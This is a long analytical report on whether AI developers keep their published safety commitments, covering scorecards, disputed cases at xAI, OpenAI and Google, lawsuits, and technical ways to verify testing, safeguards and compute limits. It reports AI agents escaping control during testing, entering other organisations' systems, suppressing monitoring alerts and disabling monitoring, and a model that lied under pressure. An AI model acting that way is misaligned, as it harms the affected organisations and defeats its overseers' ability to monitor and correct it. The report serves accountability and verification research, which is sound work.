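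OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple came last with four (13%). The average was 53%. The companies did worst on the three indicators for protecting model weights, where they averaged 17%, or eight of the 48 points available to all 16 companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned those eight points, and the other 11 companies scored zero.

A company can score zero because it disclosed nothing, even if it did the work. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reason to withhold details that could help thieves. Some of the companies that scored zero on securing model weights hardly develop models. Apple had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off.

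The high scores are also limited evidence that companies kept their commitments, because the researchers relied on the companies' own documents. A company that announced an insider-threat programme but never staffed it could still have earned the point. The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since many of them might have tested their models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, listing what they did about each one. The White House didn't ask for such a report in 2023, and the September 2026 accord doesn't require one.

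### Grades for frameworks and for companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored what twelve companies promised in their frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51%, so the low scores are partly a matter of choice. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, although other industries offer plenty of examples to follow.

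These scores measure what companies promise, so a company that scored 8% could have a better record of keeping its promises than one that scored 34%, perhaps because it made fewer. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important actions such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues concluded that this vagueness makes it difficult to determine whether a company has kept its commitments. They also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

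The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than whether companies keep their promises. Only four of the summer edition's 37 indicators concern safety frameworks, while others cover topics including user privacy, military use and the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven reviewers graded nine companies using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

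A poor grade in the index doesn't show that a company broke a commitment. DeepSeek had published no framework, so it had none to violate. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers that release their models' weights, because their customers add their own safety controls. xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba also didn't answer the institute's survey, so they may have missed credit for work that isn't known outside the companies. The reviewers decided for themselves how to weigh the evidence, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't work out how far a broken promise lowered any grade. Even the reviewers' complaint about pledges to pause, such as Anthropic's, is about promises that companies changed.

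Checking whether a company kept a promise means comparing the promise's exact wording with what the company did. The Midas Project has done this more than anyone else. Gallagher, who writes for the group, is both the accuser and the main source of evidence in the xAI and Google cases below.

### xAI's limit on dishonest models

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul agreed to publish their frameworks by February 2025. xAI, one of the signatories, published a draft that month, but it consisted largely of placeholders. The company did not publish a more complete version until August, six months late.

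Other signatories did worse. Only twelve companies had a framework by the end of 2025, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had apparently not published one. Those that signed after the Seoul summit may have had more time. Still, publishing a document is about the easiest safety commitment to keep and the easiest for outsiders to check.

xAI's August framework included an unusually precise promise. As Gallagher describes it, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will say things it does not believe when someone puts it under pressure. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%.

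xAI's answer was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply. The Midas Project thinks the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but it must be the rate of lying if the model was just below the limit, as she writes.

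The limit and the score are both public, so this dispute can be settled without another test. It depends on whether the framework exempted coding models on the day xAI released this one. If it didn't, xAI broke its promise within a week of making it. An exemption that a company first mentions after a model has failed deserves little weight, even if there is a sensible technical argument for it. The later score of 49% is harder to interpret. xAI may have made its model more honest because of the limit, which would be a success for written promises, or it may have trained the model to do better on this particular test.

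### The coding model that OpenAI called High

The February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether OpenAI's promised protection against misalignment applied only to models that can work independently for long periods. OpenAI evidently anticipated the problem. In the introduction to the safety report it published with the model, it wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29, according to Gallagher, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It also gave its narrower interpretation of the commitment in that report.

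This is a weak way to change a promise, though better than inventing an excuse afterwards. OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me" and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it.

The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, because the model's less advanced predecessor had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI told Nolan that substitute tests had shown no such autonomy and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

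Drafts or minutes from April 2025, when OpenAI wrote the framework, could help decide the case by showing whether OpenAI meant to include an autonomy condition. If it did, an outside evaluator would also have to test the released model for autonomy, using a method both sides had accepted in advance. OpenAI controls the drafts and has said it has no definitive test. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented misalignment safeguards, this time for large-scale internal use of models.

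### Google's Deep Think and the model underneath

On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google commits to evaluating a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

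The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that Google had run additional safety tests that showed the update was fit for release. The following week Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card (Google's equivalent of OpenAI's system cards) for it. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, and that for seven days the public had been using a frontier model whose evaluations Google had not published.

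The test score alone doesn't prove this, since a model can do much better on puzzles when it has longer to think. But Google's first answer is weak even if true. Google's commitment depends on whether performance has materially increased, and an update could greatly increase performance without replacing the underlying model.

Google's second answer is stronger. If it ran the additional evaluations before 12 February, it probably kept its promise to evaluate, and the remaining complaint is that it published nothing about them at the time. Two records would show whether it did: the exact version of the model that served Deep Think users that week, and the dates and results of the tests on that version. Google has both, and releasing the version number and the dates would reveal very little to competitors.

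### Missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and Astra

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it describes as "focused on specific regulatory obligations". According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, chemical, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It also committed to assigning the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier has its own safeguards.

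OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project found no tier for any of them in the system cards, which makes 12 missing tiers. It accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. If each release counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident it had complied. It called its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit the law. OpenAI had assessed some of these risks, since it classed Astra as Critical for cybersecurity under the older framework. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI did publish tests of whether Astra could evade its monitors, which are relevant to loss of control, though it did not use the results to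 assign a tier.

Whether OpenAI broke its commitment depends on whether it promised to publish the tiers or only to assign them. If it promised to publish them, the system cards are enough to show a breach. If it promised only to assign them, it may have done so privately, and outsiders would need a dated internal record for each model to check. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing that record. The tiers also determine which safeguards a model requires, so without them outsiders can't tell which safeguards the newer document required for Astra.

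The legal position has changed since February. The Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI now has a separate document for complying with SB 53, as Anthropic does, so breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework may no longer violate that law.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

A number can make a commitment look more precise than it is, as an older promise from OpenAI shows. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly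 turned down the team's requests for more computing power.

OpenAI never published how much computing power it had secured or how much the team used, so outsiders could not calculate the team's share. The wording allowed very different results. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and had a million three years later. A fifth of the original chips would be 20,000, or 2% of the later total, but someone who remembered the promise as "20% of OpenAI's computing power" would expect 200,000. It was also unclear whether the team would have its share for all four years or draw on a fixed budget, and whether other safety research counted.

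The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still say that the deadline hasn't passed. The best evidence that it was not on course to keep the promise comes from Kahn's sources. If the team's members had not talked to a journalist, outsiders could not have told whether OpenAI was keeping the promise.

### What regulators have done

No regulator appears to have taken public action under SB 53 so far. When the Midas Project made its accusation in February, the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. The law is untested, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

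SB 53 was little help after the Hugging Face attack either, because it did not cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both, called this a mistake.

Officials have instead used older powers. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama announced a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law nationally, had subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI. A subpoena is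 a demand for information, so none of these steps means that an official has found a broken promise.

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco, in what Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks.

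IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) sets out two legal claims, neither of which is a claim under SB 53:

- **Unfair competition.** California law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
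- **Public nuisance.** This covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

The first claim matters more for written promises. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, despite assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of flouting its own policies. If a court agrees, a safety promise could bind a company even when no AI law requires the company to keep it, because advertising a promise while breaking it would deceive the public.

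OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has identified. The company says it has published a technical report since the attack, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

Bonta wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count violations differently, but the order and the surrender of profits are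 probably the more serious threats to OpenAI.

The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI. The complaint, as quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), alleges that the company refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" and answered subpoenas with "just a smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If the allegation is true, even a state with subpoena powers struggled to find out what had happened at a company already under investigation. Consumer law can punish a false promise, but usually only after something has gone wrong visibly enough for officials to investigate.

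### Four ways for a promise to fail

The table sorts the disputed cases by whether critics allege that a company kept a promise late, reinterpreted it, did not apply it to a new version, or made it in a form that nobody could verify. It also lists what a status record would have shown.

| Case | Alleged failure | What a status record would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's framework | Late | An overdue entry from February 2025 |
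| Grok Code Fast 1 | Reinterpreted | A score of 71.9% against a limit of 50%, and the date on which xAI first claimed an exemption |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Reinterpreted | A safeguard marked "disputed" before release |
| Google's Deep Think | Not applied to a new version | Which model version each evaluation covered |
| GPT-5.6 and Astra | Not applied to a new version | Blank risk tiers at three releases in a row |
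| OpenAI's 20% promise | Unverifiable | OpenAI's own figures, if it supplied any |

A record would have revealed the late framework and the missing tiers almost automatically, because anyone can see a blank entry or a missed date. It would probably have been most useful for the tiers, because the Midas Project published its analysis after the third release, whereas a regulator with a shared record could have asked about the first one in June.

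For the promises that were reinterpreted, a record would have exposed the disagreement earlier but not resolved it. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a company releases a model. A regulator who saw a safeguard for GPT-5.3-Codex marked "disputed" would still have needed the authority to decide who was right, or at least to delay the release until someone decided.

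In the Deep Think case, the record's reliability would depend on who filled it in. If Google entered "Gemini 3 Pro" and the Midas Project's suspicion is correct, the entry would have been false and would have made the release look properly tested. The computing promise would be even harder to verify, because OpenAI could have entered "20%, on track" every quarter and readers would have had no more reason to believe those entries than the original announcement.

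### Promises that companies appear to have kept

These cases don't show how often developers break their promises. The Midas Project looks for breaches, and journalists rarely report that a company did what it said it would do. The sample also leaves out companies that promise little, since a developer with no framework can't be caught violating one. OpenAI appears several times partly because it publishes detailed commitments that critics can check.

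The study of the White House commitments avoids this problem because the researchers started with a fixed list and looked for evidence on every item. The average score was 53%, meaning they found satisfactory evidence for roughly 254 of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. This is the closest figure to an overall rate of kept commitments, but it measures how often companies published evidence of keeping a promise and covers only the period up to the end of 2024.

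Some of that evidence is fairly solid. At least one company earned full marks on six of the eight commitments. Since then, the Future of Life Institute has credited Google DeepMind with strong protection for its watermarks, which help people identify AI-generated content, and Meta with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks. Both practices correspond to promises the companies made to the White House in 2023. Outsiders can check them more easily than they can check the security of model weights, because Google's watermarks are in its products and researchers who report flaws to Meta find out whether it pays. Most of the companies with frameworks also kept the basic promise they made in Seoul to publish one.

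Anthropic also kept a commitment when it switched early to ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, though the commitment was slightly weaker than the original because the company had just loosened the part about insider theft.

OpenAI seems to have kept a more recent commitment. On 16 September 2026 it published a framework for disclosing incidents in which its models misbehave, and said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. In early October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta cites this disclosure in his lawsuit, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He has good reason to use it, because it is relevant to whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were true. But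 other developers will notice that OpenAI's disclosure became evidence against it, and their lawyers may advise them to promise less disclosure.

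## What verifying each kind of commitment would require

Some disputes over AI developers' promises can be settled by checking dates. Anyone could see from xAI's website that its framework was late. Settling the Deep Think dispute would require evidence from Google's own servers about which model was answering users in February 2026.

The table compares six common kinds of commitment.

| Commitment | Evidence needed | Access it takes | How a false claim could survive | Do the means exist today? |
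|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish or appoint something | The dated document, or the appointee's name and contract | Little or none | The company edits the document later, or gives the appointee no real work | Yes |
| Test before release | Results, with proof of which model took the test and when | The model and the records of every test run | The company tests a different version or leaves out bad results | Partly; sealed tests have worked on small models |
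| Keep a safeguard active | Proof of what the live service is running, and surprise tests | The live service, including versions for large customers | The company switches the safeguard off between checks or for some users | Surprise tests, yes; continuous proof, not from the leading developers |
| Protect model weights | Results of attack exercises, access records, security inspections | Security systems and premises | A thief has already made a copy without leaving a trace | Partly; nobody can prove that no copy exists |
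| Control internal deployment | A full list of models in use, usage logs, staff accounts | Close to an employee's | Staff use a model or copy that is not on the list | Partly, where the company invites evaluators in |
| Limit or pause training | Records of what every chip did, and a count of the chips | Data centres and cloud providers' records | The company disguises the training as other work or does it elsewhere | Rough checks, yes; precise ones, no |

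### Publishing something or appointing someone

Outsiders can check most promises of this kind by saving a copy of the document or, as with the White House accord, asking for the auditor's name and the date of the contract. To find out whether an auditor's appointment is more than a formality, a regulator would also need to see what the auditor may examine and how many days of work the company is paying for. The regulator would need the power to demand the contract, but no new technology.

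### A fingerprint for each model version

Promises about tests and safeguards concern a particular system, so an auditor has to know which system a result describes, and the model's name is not enough to identify it. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same request to six OpenAI model names for two months and collected 69,600 of the labels that OpenAI returns to identify the configuration behind each answer. None of the names kept a single label, even those that included a date, which developers treat as a sign of a fixed version. The steadiest, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, returned 37 different labels, and the most common one came with only 18.8% of its answers.

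The result shows that an auditor cannot use the name or the label to confirm that today's system is the one somebody tested last month. The model itself may not have changed 36 times, since OpenAI does not document exactly what changes the label, and new hardware might do it.

A cryptographic hash would identify the system much more reliably. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single number in it gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the file, so Larkfield, the invented developer, could publish the hash of build 4.1 without revealing the model. If an evaluator records the hash of the version it tested and the customers' version has a different hash, they are not using the tested version. A check of this kind would have caught the mismatch between the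 737 MAX and its outdated safety assessment.

The developer has to hash more than the weights, because a hosted model's behavior also depends on its standing instructions, filters, tools and settings, and on the software that runs it. If Larkfield hashed only the weights, it could switch off its cyber filter without changing the hash. But a hash of everything changes with every trivial correction, so it cannot show which changes are large enough to need a new test.

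### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

A hash identifies a system but does not show who tested it or when. The developer and the evaluator can add that information by signing dated entries in the status record. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key. If the evaluator signs the entry "build 4.0, 93% blocked, 27 March", Larkfield cannot change 93 to 97 without invalidating the signature, though it could still delete the entry.

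An append-only log makes deletion visible as well. Engineers usually build one as a hash tree. Software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. Changing or removing any entry changes the root. Larkfield would publish a new root whenever it added entries, and the regulator and anyone else could keep a copy.

Suppose the log has 1,024 entries and Larkfield wants to prove that the failed March test is one of them, without revealing the other 1,023. The bottom level of the tree has 1,024 hashes, the next has 512, then 256, and so on down to the root. Since 2^10 = 1,024, ten steps lead from any entry to the root. At each step the checker needs only one hash it does not already have, which is the other half of the pair:

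h₁ = H(h₀, s₁), h₂ = H(h₁, s₂), … , h₁₀ = H(h₉, s₁₀)

H is the hash function, h₀ is the hash of the March entry, and s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten hashes that Larkfield supplies, along with their left or right positions. If h₁₀ equals the published root, the entry is in the log. At 32 bytes each, the ten hashes take up 320 bytes. A log of about a million entries would need 20 hashes.

A similar proof shows that a new version of the log contains all of the old one unaltered. Larkfield could still cheat by showing the regulator one log and the public another, so several independent bodies should keep the roots and compare them. It could also sign a false entry or never log a failure. Hashing wouldn't detect either, because it only reveals changes made after an entry is logged.

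### Tests in a sealed environment

An evaluator who sends secret test questions to a company's ordinary service reveals them to the company, which might later train its model on them, even by accident. The company does not want to hand over its weights either. A sealed computing environment, or enclave, is meant to protect both sides. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also uses a secret its manufacturer installed to derive a key for signing attestations, which contain hashes of the software running inside the enclave.

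Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe what they believe is the first such test of one organisation's secret frontier-class model on another's secret questions. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions came from the reserve set of a safety benchmark called AILuminate, which no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The method has five main steps:

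1. One party rents a computer with an enclave and starts the agreed software.
2. Each party compares the attestation with the hashes it expects, so that it knows which software will handle its secrets.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both encrypted.
4. Each party approves the code that the other wants to run.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever party they have agreed on.

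The evaluators came from AVERI, a research institute where Brundage works. They still had to trust Google a good deal. AVERI could not inspect all of the code that runs Gemini because some of it is proprietary. Google also supplied the cloud computer and the service that signed and verified the attestation report. Half of the paper's 30 authors work for Google, though the paper states these limits openly.

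Enclaves also have weaknesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's enclave technologies. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, warns that the design of enclaves does not protect them against an attacker with physical access to the machine. A developer that runs its own data centre has this access, so a sealed test deserves more trust if it runs in a data centre that the developer does not control.

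*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends the method so that customers can check that they are using the model that was tested. The enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to the result, and publishes it in a public log. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave loads it only if its hash matches the one in the log. The prototype used a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge and the uncompressed one 58.9%, so an attestation for one is only rough evidence about the other.

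The prototype was also expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave, compared with $2.61 on ordinary processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Newer hardware has largely removed this problem. The cryptography survey reports that sealed computing on Nvidia's chips adds less than 7% overhead for a small Llama model and almost none for a larger one.

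These methods can prove which model ran which test, but not that the test was any good. A chip can sign the result of a test that has only ten easy questions, or one that the model recognised as a test. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that researchers had nearly solved, in theory, the problem of proving which model ran which test for basic tests, but that the science of making good tests still needed substantial progress.

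A company can also mislead people with genuine results by publishing only the best ones. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that a leading developer tested 27 private variants of its models on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer. The remedy is to log every test before it starts, so that anyone checking the log can see which tests have no result and ask why.

### Keeping a safeguard active

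A promise to keep a filter running covers every request until the company withdraws the model, unlike a test before release, which covers one version at one time. The best evidence would be an attestation with each answer, showing which model and filters produced it. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service that provides part of this evidence. Before loading a model, the service's startup software compares the downloaded weights with hashes fixed in the attested software, so the operator cannot swap the model unnoticed.

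Customers of the leading developers cannot get such proof yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google sells sealed computing but does not offer it for ordinary requests to Gemini on its cloud platform, and that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any way of running their models sealed. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), OpenAI is working on this with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, but a substantial gap remains between demonstrations and production systems. The chips are now less of an obstacle. In 2024 Nvidia's protection worked only on a single chip, which is too little for the largest models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer version that also encrypts the links between several chips.

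Until developers offer attestation, a regulator can test the live service by surprise. An evaluator opens ordinary-looking accounts, sends requests that the filter should block and records whether it does. This works only if the company cannot tell the evaluator from a customer. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a provider that knows the test questions could change its system and tune the new version to give the old answers. The evaluator should keep changing its accounts, locations and questions. Even then, the test would miss any version that the company gives only to its staff or a few large customers.

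### Sampling the updates

A developer may update its model too often for an auditor to examine every update. Suppose that Larkfield made 40 updates in a year and promised to retest its filter after each one, but never did so for four of them. If an auditor picks ten updates at random, the chance of finding at least one of the four is:

1 − (36/40 × 35/39 × … × 27/31) ≈ 70%

The part in brackets is the chance that Larkfield did retest all ten of the updates checked. An auditor who checks 20 updates has about a 95% chance of finding a skipped test. If Larkfield had skipped only one test, 20 checks would find it only half the time, so sampling is better at detecting repeated skipping than a single lapse.

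Both figures depend on the list of 40 updates being complete. If Larkfield leaves the four untested updates off the list, the auditor can check the other 36 and find nothing wrong. The shared record therefore has to guarantee that the list is complete. One way to do this is for the auditor to collect hashes of the versions that customers actually receive from the live service and look each one up in the log. Any hash missing from the log belongs to an unlisted update.

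Larkfield should also publish the root of the log before the auditor draws the sample. Otherwise it could see which updates the auditor picks, run the missing tests and add the results with earlier dates.

### Protecting the weights

To verify a commitment to protect model weights from theft, an auditor has to examine the defences by hiring people to attack them, checking who can access the weights and inspecting the premises. Hashes don't help, because a stolen copy has the same hash as the original. The auditor can judge the results against RAND's five levels of security for model weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) stated that no company then met the third level, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Some companies have since strengthened their security, as Anthropic did with its ASL-3 protections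 in 2025.

Some defences are fairly easy to check, such as a limit on how much data can leave the data centre. If Larkfield's weights take up 2 terabytes and its equipment lets out only 50 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 40 days to copy them over the network, even with nobody else using the connection. An inspector could confirm the limit by trying to exceed it.

No outsider can confirm a developer's promise that "our weights are secure". A successful inspection shows that the defences worked against particular attackers on particular dates, but not that nobody copied the weights the year before. A better promise would name the defences and specify how often testers will attack them.

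### Internal deployment

Customers can at least send requests to a released model, but outsiders have no access to one that only staff use. Scher and Thiergart set out two conditions for verifying a claim about every use of a model: the checker must know about all the running copies, and each copy must have the promised oversight. The first condition is harder to meet. If Larkfield monitors 20 copies of build 4.0 and a research team runs a 21st without monitoring, a checker who reads the logs from the 20 will find nothing wrong.

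An evaluator would therefore compare several records kept by different people. The log of models should match the list of programs running on the company's chips, and both should match what engineers say they use. This requires the kind of access METR now has at Anthropic. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep the weights in a few closely monitored places, which would also protect them from theft. But staff would find this less convenient, and the controls would have to work against the company's own employees.

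### Limits on computing power and pauses

A company that promises to pause training has to account for what its chips did instead. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions:

1. Did the company do the computing work it declared, in the way it declared?
2. Did that work follow the rules?
3. Did the known data centres do anything else?
4. Does anyone have data centres or large groups of chips that nobody has declared?

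Regulators mostly rely on what companies tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain had no independent technical way to verify the computing power that companies report using for training.

The third question is partly arithmetic. Suppose Larkfield has 10,000 AI chips and has promised a pause. In a 30-day month, the chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours (10,000 × 24 × 30). If an auditor confirms that 6.9 million of these were used to answer customers' requests, 300,000 remain unexplained. That is too few for a forbidden training run that needs 2 million chip-hours. Over seven months, however, the unexplained hours would add up to 2.1 million, which is enough. A long pause therefore needs more precise accounting than a short one.

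Confirming the 6.9 million is harder. For each declared task, the auditor can rerun a randomly chosen part on a computer that both sides trust and check whether the results match. But chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a company that declares a training run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, including repeated calculations. If the company could avoid the repetition, it could use a third of the chips' operations for something else.

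Rougher checks are available now. Cloud providers keep billing records of who used which chips, and a power meter shows whether a data centre is busy. But a developer that stops training can use the same chips to serve customers, so its power use may hardly fall. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, although nobody has systematically tested it against a company trying to fool it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, which would give auditors better raw evidence about known chips but not about hidden ones.

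Researchers designed many of these methods for treaties between rival states. Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to design each one and put it into use:

| Method | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Register and count AI chips | Under 1 year |
| Confirm that a data centre has no power | Under 1 year |
| Restrict the data links between groups of chips | Under 1 year |
| Interview staff and set up whistleblower programmes | Under 1 year |
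| Prove that the tested model is the one in use | 1–4 years |
| Rerun parts of declared computing work | 1–5 years |
| Have chips prove their own location | 2–4 years |
| Attach secure monitoring processors to AI chips | 2–5 years |

They had low confidence in most of these figures, and they assumed political will like that in the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks. That political will has not emerged in the two years since they wrote. In April 2026 Ansari still classed cryptographic proof of training and on-chip meters for computing operations as needing research. Ansari also cited an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

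The restriction on data links is the most interesting of the quick options. An inspector would let perhaps 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with any others. The group could still answer customers' text requests efficiently, but it could not usefully join thousands of other chips in a large training run. Ansari reports doubts about how long the restriction would work, because start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) over ordinary internet connections between continents. Frontier models are much larger, so the restriction might still delay training one, but a treaty could not rely on it for long.

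Baker and colleagues are similarly cautious. They describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but expect a state could get around the three technical sources until researchers make substantial progress. They set a demanding standard because they have in mind a government determined to cheat. A national regulator that can search a company's premises and punish its managers for lying could use weaker tools.

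Undeclared chips may be the hardest problem. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest belong to smaller known companies or to owners in China, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller ones start to look like any other building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other kinds of monitoring, as developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips.

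A pause also becomes harder to maintain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to stop frontier development while the supply of computing power keeps growing. The more computing power a cheating country has, the sooner its secret project can match the best existing models, and the less time the other country has to respond. In one example, the incentives to cooperate last 18.9 months. The exact number depends on the model's assumptions, but the overall result suggests that an agreement should strengthen inspections over time or limit the production of new chips.

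Even a perfect count of chips would not verify a pause in research on better algorithms, which could later make the same chips more productive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check such a restriction, including search warrants and reviews of training code. Scher warns that some are not ready and others might prove undesirable.

### What employees can reveal

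Employees can notice things that no attestation covers, such as a manager asking for a failed test to be left out of the log. People familiar with the work of OpenAI's safety team revealed the team's shortfall in computing power. Frontier models also have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, excluding most of the people who build and maintain data centres.

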